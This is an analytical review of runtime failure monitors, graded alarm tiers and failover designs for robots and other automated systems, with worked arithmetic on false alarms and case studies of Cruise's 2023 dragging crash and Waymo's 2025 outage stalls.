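FIPER detects 91% of failures but also raises false alarms in more than a third of successful runs. If a policy fails in 10 of every 100 runs, FIPER would catch about nine failures and interrupt about 31 successful runs, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. Römer and colleagues note that this many false alarms might be acceptable for a surgical robot but not in a warehouse where a person has to check every alarm.

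The 91% is also an average that weights five tasks equally. Three are simulated and account for 1,500 of the 1,540 test runs. On those three, FIPER detected an average of 86% of failures and raised false alarms in 46% of successful runs. On the two real tasks, which had 20 runs each, it detected every failure. It raised false alarms in 30% of successful runs when the robot folded a rope into a pretzel and in 7% when it pushed a chair.

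Even the two conformal thresholds produced more false alarms than intended. Their intended rates averaged 5.5%, but the actual rates with the AND rule were 13% and 16%. The tests included unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The team also used the same runs to train the novelty networks and then for calibration. Those runs looked more familiar than new ones would, which probably set the threshold too low.

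FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, detects failures from the scene alone. It trains a model that converts the policy's summary of each scene into random noise. Scenes like those in successful runs produce typical noise values, while unfamiliar scenes produce extreme ones. Römer and colleagues tested their version of this score, which detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. At the same false-alarm rate, FIPER with the AND rule and the band threshold detected 72% of failures but raised its alarms later, at an average of 47% of the maximum run length, compared with 35% for the FAIL-Detect score.

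Comparisons run by a competitor need some caution. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm) above 90% for their consistency score on the T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues found 71% using data from the same project, but they tested a modified version of Sentinel that used a sliding window instead of a running total.

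### Learning from failed runs

Other monitors learn from failures as well as successes. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that these activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so the network may learn what its training tasks look like and do poorly on new ones. SAFE also can't monitor a commercial policy whose internals are inaccessible.

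Their alternative, ActProbe, calculates two numbers from the movements the policy outputs. The first is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive plans, which is similar to Sentinel's comparison but needs no extra sampling. The second is the overall size of the planned movements, which is useful because oversized corrections often precede a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters tracks both numbers through the run and estimates the probability of failure, taking about three milliseconds per estimate.

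Huang and colleagues call ActProbe a pure action-space detector, but the network also receives the elapsed time and a description of the task. The description strongly affects AUC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one (50% is no better than guessing). On coffee-making tasks, AUC was 82% with the correct description, 63% for a version without one, and 40% with an unrelated one.

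The main tests cover four robot policies on two simulated collections of household and tabletop tasks, with 50 training runs per task. Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe reached an average AUC of 75.8%, compared with 71.1% for the strongest version of SAFE overall. On tasks absent from the training data, it led that version by 9 percentage points. Other methods sometimes outperformed SAFE on these new tasks, and ActProbe's lead over the best competitor in each setting ranged from 0.7 to 6.2 points. On familiar tasks, a version of SAFE beat ActProbe in two of five settings.

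Huang and colleagues also report that ActProbe improves a combined measure of accuracy and speed by 12.7% on average. They vary the threshold, plot accuracy against alarm time, and compare the areas that the curves enclose. The figure does not mean that ActProbe catches 12.7% more failures.

ActProbe did much worse on a real humanoid robot. The team trained it in simulation and tested it on two new picking tasks, with 12 runs each. It was correct in six runs on one task and five on the other, which was better than its competitors. But its total of 11 correct runs out of 24 was lower than a monitor would have achieved by always raising an alarm or never raising one, since whichever was correct more often would have been right in at least 12 runs.

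Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to judge an action before the robot takes it, so their monitor, *ReAP*, is similar to an action filter. They first train a network to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second network uses the current scene and the proposed movements to predict how the first network would represent the scene afterwards. The first network's final layer turns that prediction into a future risk. *ReAP* raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

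Liu and colleagues rank monitors mainly by *time-weighted accuracy*, a measure adapted from the FIPER work:

½ × (average share of each failed run left after the alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

A missed failure counts as zero. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the start scores 0.5, and so does one that never raises an alarm. On ten long simulated tasks with the OpenVLA policy, ReAP scored 0.701 and the better version of SAFE scored 0.622, a relative gain of 12.7% for ReAP. ActProbe's figure is the same only by coincidence.

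The table gives detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published scores, for OpenVLA and a second policy, π₀. Alarm time is the share of the run that had passed when the monitor flagged a failure, averaged over the failures it detected.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: detected / false alarms | OpenVLA: alarm time | π₀: detected / false alarms | π₀: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 81% / 27% | 17% | 78% / 5% | 22% |
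| SAFE (better version) | 49% / 12% | 27% | 84% / 11% | 26% |
| FIPER | 69% / 7% | 73% | 85% / 12% | 43% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 30% / 24% | 37% | 84% / 12% | 35% |

ReAP raised the earliest alarms with both policies. With OpenVLA it also detected the most failures, but it raised the most false alarms. With π₀ it detected fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than the others.

Prediction accounts for only part of ReAP's speed. Liu and colleagues ran its two halves separately, counting each missed failure as a full run. The predictive half raised its alarm earlier than the current-risk half, by about 4% of the run with OpenVLA and 0.5% with π₀. Combining the halves led to a larger gain in speed, because ReAP then has two chances to raise an alarm. With OpenVLA, the combination also increased the false alarm rate to 27%, compared with 21% for the current-risk half alone and 23% for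 the predictive half alone.

### How early are the warnings?

These figures measure the time from the start of the run to the alarm, not the lead time, which is the time from the alarm to the failure. Suppose a robot has 24 seconds to close a box and crushes the lid after five. An alarm at seven seconds looks early because it comes less than a third of the way through the run, but it is two seconds after the failure.

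The training labels don't mark the moment of failure either. Huang and colleagues label every step of a failed run as a failure, including the first steps, when nothing may have gone wrong yet. Liu and colleagues raise the target risk steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. Halfway through, the target is 0.5 whether the robot dropped the cup long before or is about to drop it. Such labels are easy to produce because they require only the final outcome, but we can't use them to tell whether an alarm came before the mistake.

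Measuring time as a share of the run can also make a monitor look better than it is. Huang and colleagues use the highest score in the first quarter of each run. If failed runs last longer, their first quarter contains more steps, so the score has more chances to rise. This affects every monitor in the comparison, so it casts more doubt on the AUC values than on the ranking. On average, FIPER flagged failed chair runs at 27% of the maximum length, or about six planning steps, while the average chair run lasted only eight.

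In tests by Agia and colleagues with unfamiliar boxes, Sentinel raised its alarm after an average of 14 seconds out of 24. On the real chair task it took 9.6 seconds. The vision-language model is slower. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer a query, more than half the time allowed for closing the box. The researchers use it only for steady failures, which they consider less urgent. They say Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them, but Agia's later dissertation, which includes the same system, describes its monitoring methods as detecting "impending failures".

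Huang and colleagues claim that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure becomes visible, and they illustrate this with an example run. To test the claim more widely, someone would have to watch each failed run, mark when the robot could no longer recover, and compare that time with the time of the alarm. The alarm would have to come early enough for the robot to stop or hand over control before that point.

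## Tiered warnings: what graded alarm levels add

An operator with a single threshold has to choose between an early alarm that is often false and a reliable one that comes late. The lender in the earlier example faced this choice between thresholds of 24% and 26% for its monthly error rate, but it could use both. An analyst might look at recent loans once the rate passes 24%, and the lender would change how it makes decisions once the rate passes 26%.

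An extra threshold adds no information, because both alarms use the same error rate. It helps only if the operator responds less disruptively to the lower alarm, where the evidence is weaker.

### The Drift Detection Method

João Gama and colleagues published an early two-level design, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, still lists it among the commonly used drift detectors. After i labelled predictions, the method computes the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and signals at two levels:

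warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

At the warning level, the method starts to store new cases. If p + s then reaches the drift level, the method trains a new model on those cases and starts counting again. If p + s falls back, the method discards the stored cases.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 cases. Then s_min is about 0.0095, the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the running share p rises slowly because the first 1,000 cases still count towards it. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, the warning comes after about 106 further cases and the drift signal after about 239. By then the method has stored about 133 cases, all from after the change. That may be too few to train a complex model, but without the warning level the operator would have no such set of recent cases.

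The warning does not make the drift signal come sooner. Both signals also come later when the stable history is longer. After 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the warning comes about 310 cases after the same jump, and the drift signal comes about 640 cases after it.

Many warnings will be false, because the method checks after every case and compares the result with the best one so far. False warnings matter little when the only response is to store some data.

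### A ladder of responses

Recent proposals have more levels and involve people as well as software. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder of responses for AI systems that run operations such as supply chains. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the range of actions it may take. If the breach persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise its actions. Each escalation has a named owner, and a log records the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason. The paper is conceptual and does not test the ladder.

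For the lender, a ladder might look like this, with thresholds and deadlines chosen only for illustration:

| Tier | Signal | Persistence rule | Response | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | An input feature fails its weekly drift test | None | Store recent applications | Monitoring software | At once |
| Notify | Error rate above 24% | One month | Look for the cause | Model analyst | Five working days |
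| Restrict | Error rate above 24% | Two months in a row | Send all but the safest applications to loan officers | Head of credit risk | One working day |
| Stop | Most credit scores missing | One hour | Suspend automated decisions | Duty manager | One hour |

The lender has to settle these details before an alarm sounds. Yousef and colleagues likewise advise pathology laboratories to set escalation thresholds in advance and to measure the burden of false alerts.

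A persistence rule delays an alarm until the signal has lasted for some time. This reduces false alarms, but so does a higher threshold, and the persistence rule may not detect a shift any faster. If the lender requires two months in a row above 23.6%, it gets false alarms as rarely as with a single month above 26%. Both rules take an average of 3.1 months to detect the shift.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found something similar when testing alarms on text from language models. The alarm sounded after 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row, with the threshold set separately for each run length to keep false alarms at 5%. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens before a failure. But the first alarm came no earlier, because it could sound only once the run was complete. Persistence rules are still useful for ignoring brief disturbances, such as an outage that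 corrupts one day's data.

### Published tiers

Dexing Liu's *ADE-PRF* (2026) proposes three warning tiers for groups of language-model agents. The tiers use three scores out of 100, which Liu calls tool density, task closure efficiency and self-healing rebound rate.

| Tier | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Tool density below 80 or task closure below 75 | Monitor more closely and prepare to intervene |
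| Orange | Tool density below 75 and task closure below 70 | Look for the cause |
| Red | Tool density below 70, task closure below 65 and self-healing below 70 | Intervene at once, for example by restarting or moving the agent |

Liu tested the tiers in 18 scenarios with scripted faults. The tiers gave a warning in all 18, compared with 4 for an older version with one threshold on an overall score. But the new version also changed the signals, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the number of tiers. Any agent that meets the orange or red condition also meets the yellow one, so a yellow tier alone would have given a warning in all 18.

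The red tier may also be too strict. Liu reports that the self-healing score fell below 70 in only 26% of "degradation events". The production system had only two such events, so the 26% presumably refers to individual readings. If so, the red tier could have triggered on at most about a quarter of those readings. The thresholds come from the same two events, and Liu has not yet measured the false-alarm rate over months of use.

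An earlier paper in the same research programme, *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026), describes one case from production. On 6 June 2026, the overall score dropped into the yellow zone and triggered an intervention while conventional indicators still looked normal. Because of the intervention, nobody can know whether the system would have collapsed.

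Thresholds chosen without enough data can make a tier useless. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that checks whether people trust an AI system to the right degree and triggers a remedy when the gap between two trust scores exceeds a threshold. With the thresholds its designers chose, it would have triggered a remedy at 103 of 144 steps. Triggering one at only half of the steps would have required thresholds two to four times as high. The designers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, but those tasks triggered the remedy least often.

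*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes graded responses for robots that have passed a certification test. A collision, excessive force or a sudden move outside the permitted area immediately starts a safe transition, regardless of other signals. A severe loss of a single ability, such as recognising people, narrows what the robot may do and requires a new evaluation. If several linked subsystems deviate far and fast at the same time, the response escalates from narrower permissions to re-evaluation, suspension and finally revocation. A weighted score of all the signals triggers only mild responses, such as more frequent checks or more human oversight.

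Eide and Holt reason that serious deterioration is rare, so any rule for combining these signals will produce many false alarms. They conclude that an unreliable trigger should have a response that causes little disruption. They also want operators to set a maximum time between an alarm and the response, and to define how a restricted robot regains its permissions. In their scheme, a person first confirms every consequential action. The robot then works under full supervision, and an audit determines whether it regains its permissions. They argue that without such a path, operators have a reason to avoid detection. They acknowledge that they have no empirical validation, false-alarm rates or tested thresholds.

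### How many alarms are true

Eide and Holt's concern about rare failures can be checked with simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects and f its false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If a robot fails in 2% of runs and its monitor detects 91% of failures, the average FIPER reached across five robot tasks, the monitor would catch about 18 of the 20 failures in 1,000 runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also interrupt about 10 of the 980 successful runs, so about 65% of its alarms would be true. At 5%, it would interrupt 49 successful runs, and only 27% of alarms would be true. At FIPER's actual false-alarm rate of 35%, about one alarm in 20 would be true.

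These shares determine which responses make sense. A response is worthwhile if the share of true alarms, multiplied by the loss that the response prevents, exceeds its cost. Suppose each alarm stops the robot for ten minutes, and the stop always prevents the failure:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs | True alarms | Smallest loss that justifies a ten-minute stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 65% | 15 minutes |
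| 5% | 67 | 27% | 37 minutes |
| 35% | 361 | 5% | 3.3 hours |

At 65%, the operator can justify stopping the robot to prevent a spill that takes 20 minutes to clean up. At 27%, stopping for the same spill would waste time overall, but a person could spend 30 seconds checking the camera feed. Even at 5%, that check is worthwhile if a failure would lose more than about ten minutes. If a failure could injure someone, the operator may be justified in stopping the robot at all three percentages. If a response prevents only half of the failures, the potential loss must be twice as large to justify it.

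The result depends heavily on how common failures are. If the robot failed in 10% of runs, 67% of alarms would be true at a 5% false-alarm rate, instead of 27%. Engineers who tune tiers on a test set full of failures will therefore overestimate how reliable the alarms are in use. Aviation has the same problem. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half of the alarms in some air-traffic conflict systems may be false.

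### Do graded alarms help people?

Psychologists have studied graded alarms since at least the 1980s. In one kind, the *likelihood alarm*, the level indicates how probable it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms that used colours or synthetic speech in 1988, on people who were also busy with another task. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks.

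Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, tested graded warnings on 40 drivers in a simulator. The drivers followed another car while using a voice-controlled email system. The car ahead braked 21 times, and three of these events were severe. About a third of the events required a response, including the last severe one but not the first two. Half of the drivers had a warning that came on at every braking and grew stronger with the danger. The other half had a single-level warning that came on only at the three severe events.

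Three drivers crashed with graded warnings and seven with single-level warnings. With so few crashes, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.144). Graded warnings also produced a larger safety margin, mainly in the severe event that required braking. When no response was needed, drivers braked in 7 of 276 events with graded warnings and 14 of 280 with single-level ones.

The experiment can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of an earlier warning. The graded system gave drivers an early sign that the car ahead was slowing, and no group had a single-level warning that came on equally early. Lee and colleagues also report that 20 other drivers trusted graded warnings more. But the significant differences were between a graded vibration in the seat and the two sound warnings, so the drivers may have preferred vibration. Each driver used the system for only about an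 hour, and the team cautions that months of exposure might change the results.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a 2014 laboratory study by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, varied the number of alarm levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. All the systems raised 68 alerts and were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, differing only in how they divided the alerts into levels.

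| System | Alert | True alerts | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The response rates imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three, if students chose at random within each colour. The number of levels did not significantly affect how many faulty containers students missed or how well they did on the ordering task. Having no clear reduction in missed faults is a serious limitation for a safety monitor, because missed failures usually do the most harm.

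Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation for the three-level result. Students acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated the three levels as two, act and ignore. If so, a single alarm with a better threshold might have worked just as well.

### Ignored warnings

The same experiment supports the main objection to tiers, that people learn to ignore the lower ones. Wiczorek and Manzey found a similar result in another experiment, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). People acted on about 70% of alarms from a single-level system. With two levels, they acted on 99% of red alarms but only 31% of yellow warnings, or 47% of all alerts, so they ignored more alerts in total.

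Supporters of tiers can reply that the students were right to ignore the yellow alerts in the three-level system, because only about six of the 34 were true and a missed fault carried the same penalty as an unnecessary repair. Wiczorek and Manzey also argue that a false warning damages trust less than a false alarm, because a warning indicates only that something might be wrong.

This reply is weaker when a missed failure is much worse than an unnecessary check. If it is ten times as bad, an alert is worth checking whenever its chance of being true exceeds one in 11, or about 9%, so the yellow alerts, at 18%, would be worth checking. The experiment used equal penalties, so it can't show whether people would adjust to unequal ones.

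It is better to leave the lowest tier to software, as the Drift Detection Method does when it stores data without alerting anyone. Some security teams use a related approach called risk-based alerting, in which software adds up small signs of risk for each user or machine and alerts an analyst only when the total crosses a threshold. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* bases its description of this approach on operational documentation, which is not evidence that the approach reduces fatigue. The survey also covers a system that learns from analysts' preferences and feedback. That system's developers report better classification of critical alerts but do not disclose the baselines they compared it with.

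No published study appears to have tested whether operators respond better to graded drift alarms for AI than to single-level ones. The technical tests don't answer this either. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated 17 software agents with soft and hard drift flags, but the monitor passed ten agents and gave the other seven hard flags, so the soft flag never appeared. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) sorts prompts to an agent into three bands, but only one band produces an alert, and the thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts.

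Results from the simulated chemical plant may not carry over to drift alarms. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, whereas harmful shifts may be rare, and analysts usually have time to investigate a drift alarm. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let participants check whether an alarm was valid. Graded alarms showed no advantage over single-level ones, even when the researchers made checking more burdensome.

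## Failover: what the system does when the alarm sounds

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response is still possible when it sounds. The timing has to satisfy this condition:

detection delay + decision time + switching time < time until harm becomes unavoidable

Both sides start from the moment the hazard appears. Harm usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, because the response itself takes time.

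Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². If the three delays add up to 0.5 seconds, it travels 0.75 metres before the brakes act and another 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.9 metres to stop. If a pallet falls 3 metres ahead, the robot must start braking within (3 − 1.125) / 1.5 = 1.25 seconds. A monitor that usually responds in half a second but occasionally takes two seconds will sometimes let the robot hit the pallet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, therefore warns against judging a safety function by its average response time.

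At half the speed, the robot needs only 0.66 metres to stop, so slowing down is a useful response for a lower warning tier. Slow monitors are useless for this kind of hazard, because this robot would travel 21 metres in the 14 seconds that Sentinel's vision-language model needed for an average query.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a design called the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

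The design has three parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, does the job well but is too complicated to verify. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The safety controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses, and doesn't have to finish the task. In the warehouse robot, it could just brake.

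The hard part is deciding when to switch to the safety controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system safe from then on. If a robot is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything. But the robot needs 1.125 metres to brake, so the state is not recoverable.

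The decision module must therefore switch while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to add a margin for how much the state can change between checks. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, the robot can travel 0.15 metres before the next check. Adding this to the 1.88 metres the robot needs, the module should switch when the wall is less than about 2.03 metres away.

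After the switch, the safety controller has full control, whereas some action filters make small adjustments to each command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* is the general name for Simplex and later designs that protect against an unverified controller while it operates. Some of these designs calculate the switching point during operation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a system that calculates every position a self-driving vehicle could reach in the near future. If any of these overlaps with an obstacle, or with a position another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. The calculation has to be fast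 because its running time adds to the delay.

Engineers disagree about how much of a failover system to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. For example, a robot could make a new movement only if it has a braking plan that avoids every obstacle from the resulting position. Otherwise, it would follow the last plan that passed. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the backup. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues proved that their design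 prevents collisions even though its neural networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

A machine can be unsafe even if each component has its own Simplex design, because the components interact. For example, a robot's arm might freeze while its base reverses, dragging whatever the arm is holding. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this with contracts that specify what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.

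### Field evidence from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in use for more than a decade. It works much like Simplex, except that the primary controller is a human pilot, who may lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), it prompts the pilot to act, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

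The developers of the Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system dealt with false alarms by making the system wait. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant", and Air Combat Command's list of design rules includes activating only when necessary to avoid a collision. Waiting is practical here because the ground doesn't move and engineers know how long the manoeuvre takes. A robot working among people has to avoid moving obstacles, and its engineers don't know how long a safe recovery will take.

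AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a newer count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

The saves are stronger evidence than the 98% figure, which describes what the system could do. But a count of saves doesn't include how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway, or how often the system took control unnecessarily. AFRL and Lockheed Martin also developed the system together, so neither count is independent.

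### When stopping is unsafe

A pull-up is nearly always the right response for an aircraft about to hit the ground, but many machines have no such default. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. It may be safer to slow down, work in a smaller area, put the object down or disable any skill that depends on a faulty sensor. Engineers call these reduced ways of operating *degraded modes*.

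Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a fixed sequence for robots in places such as hospitals. The robot secures any object it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Failing to follow the sequence counts against the robot's record even if the problem resolves itself. This rule is sensible because a lucky outcome doesn't show that the fallback works. Eide and Holt present the scheme as a proposal for testing.

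Stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash, so a car may need to keep driving after a fault. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with three channels. The normal channel drives the car. The safety channel uses simpler algorithms, fewer sensors and a separate network to manoeuvre it. The emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. A policy with four modes switches between the channels depending on which parts still work and on the driving conditions.

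Fu and colleagues proved that a mathematical model of their design meets five safety requirements. The proof covers combinations of faults that would be impractical to test on the road, but it doesn't establish that a real car matches the model. They also cite an earlier design whose developers noted that finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes. A second fault could occur in that time, so Fu and colleagues' system can degrade further from some of its degraded modes.

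### Fallbacks for software

The same principle can work in software that can check its own results. For instance, a program can sort a list with a fast but unproven algorithm, then check that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, it runs a slower algorithm that programmers have proved correct. A lender can't check a default prediction this way because it won't know the outcome for months, so it has to choose a fallback based on an alarm.

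*Rollback* restores an earlier version of the model, which works well if the latest release caused the fault. It doesn't help after a rise in interest rates, because the earlier version is just as outdated. It also doesn't undo loans the lender has already made.

A simple backup model can help when an input fails. The lender might keep a scorecard based only on income and debts, and use it whenever the credit-bureau link breaks. The scorecard would be less accurate, so the lender could reduce the maximum loan. The lender would need to test the scorecard regularly on current applications, because a backup model can drift even when it isn't in use.

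The model can also refer cases to a person or give a less specific answer. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) gives the example of a disaster-response drone that meets unfamiliar scenes. The drone could recommend that a person catalogue the area, or report that the land is flooded without identifying the type of land underneath.

Referral is safest when waiting does little harm. A loan applicant can usually wait a day, and a software agent can pause before it deletes a file. But referral only works while people can keep up. Suppose the lender receives 500 applications a day and its loan officers can review 60. They can keep up if an alarm sends them a tenth of the applications. If it sends them half, the backlog grows by 190 a day and reaches nearly 16 days of work after five days.

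### Cruise's pullover

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, programmed its cars to either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later reported that a map error had contributed by keeping the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane.

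Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timing from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 seconds | The left front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car |
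| 5.8 seconds | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to a final stop |

Remote staff connected quickly, but the car had waited only 0.05 seconds before moving again, which was too short for anyone to intervene. The dragging ended when a much cruder monitor detected that the wheels were slipping and stopped the car, even though the software never detected that a person was underneath. Without that monitor, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

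Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, and not move until it has located everyone nearby. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the opposite design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023) likewise warned that movement after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash.

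Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still in this case. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a company could test the fallback on the road for years without seeing it fail.

### Waymo's stalled cars

Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis had the opposite problem, and many stayed still when they needed to move. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars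 waiting at intersections.

For the first few hours, the cars had no notable problems. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). A Waymo representative told California regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo also acknowledged at a hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

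In an interview with Fortune (2025), Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and said the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. That fairly describes the backlog, although the software did generate the requests. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but hundreds of cars could need help for the same reason at the same time.

This can quickly overwhelm a fleet's support staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours on average. That makes 100 requests an hour, which is less than two people's work, so a team of five can normally handle them easily. But if an outage prompts 300 cars to request help within ten minutes, the team can answer only 50 of them in that time, and the last car waits about 50 minutes. An operator therefore needs to base staffing on the largest number of cars that one event could affect, rather than on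 the average number of requests.

The order of responses can also matter. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently.

Waymo's remedy gives its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but an earthquake could block roads and cause different kinds of requests. Koopman told Insurance Journal in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

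An operator could also monitor the total requests across its fleet. A sudden rise would indicate that the cars share a problem, and staff could then make one decision for a whole district instead of answering each car separately. With a threshold on that total, Waymo might have suspended its service before so many cars were waiting.

### When the fallback shares the fault

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that, besides affecting traffic lights, the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which robotaxis can use to reach remote staff. Waymo attributes its delays to the backlog, so lost connections may have played little part. But the same event could have both created the need for help and cut off access to it, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

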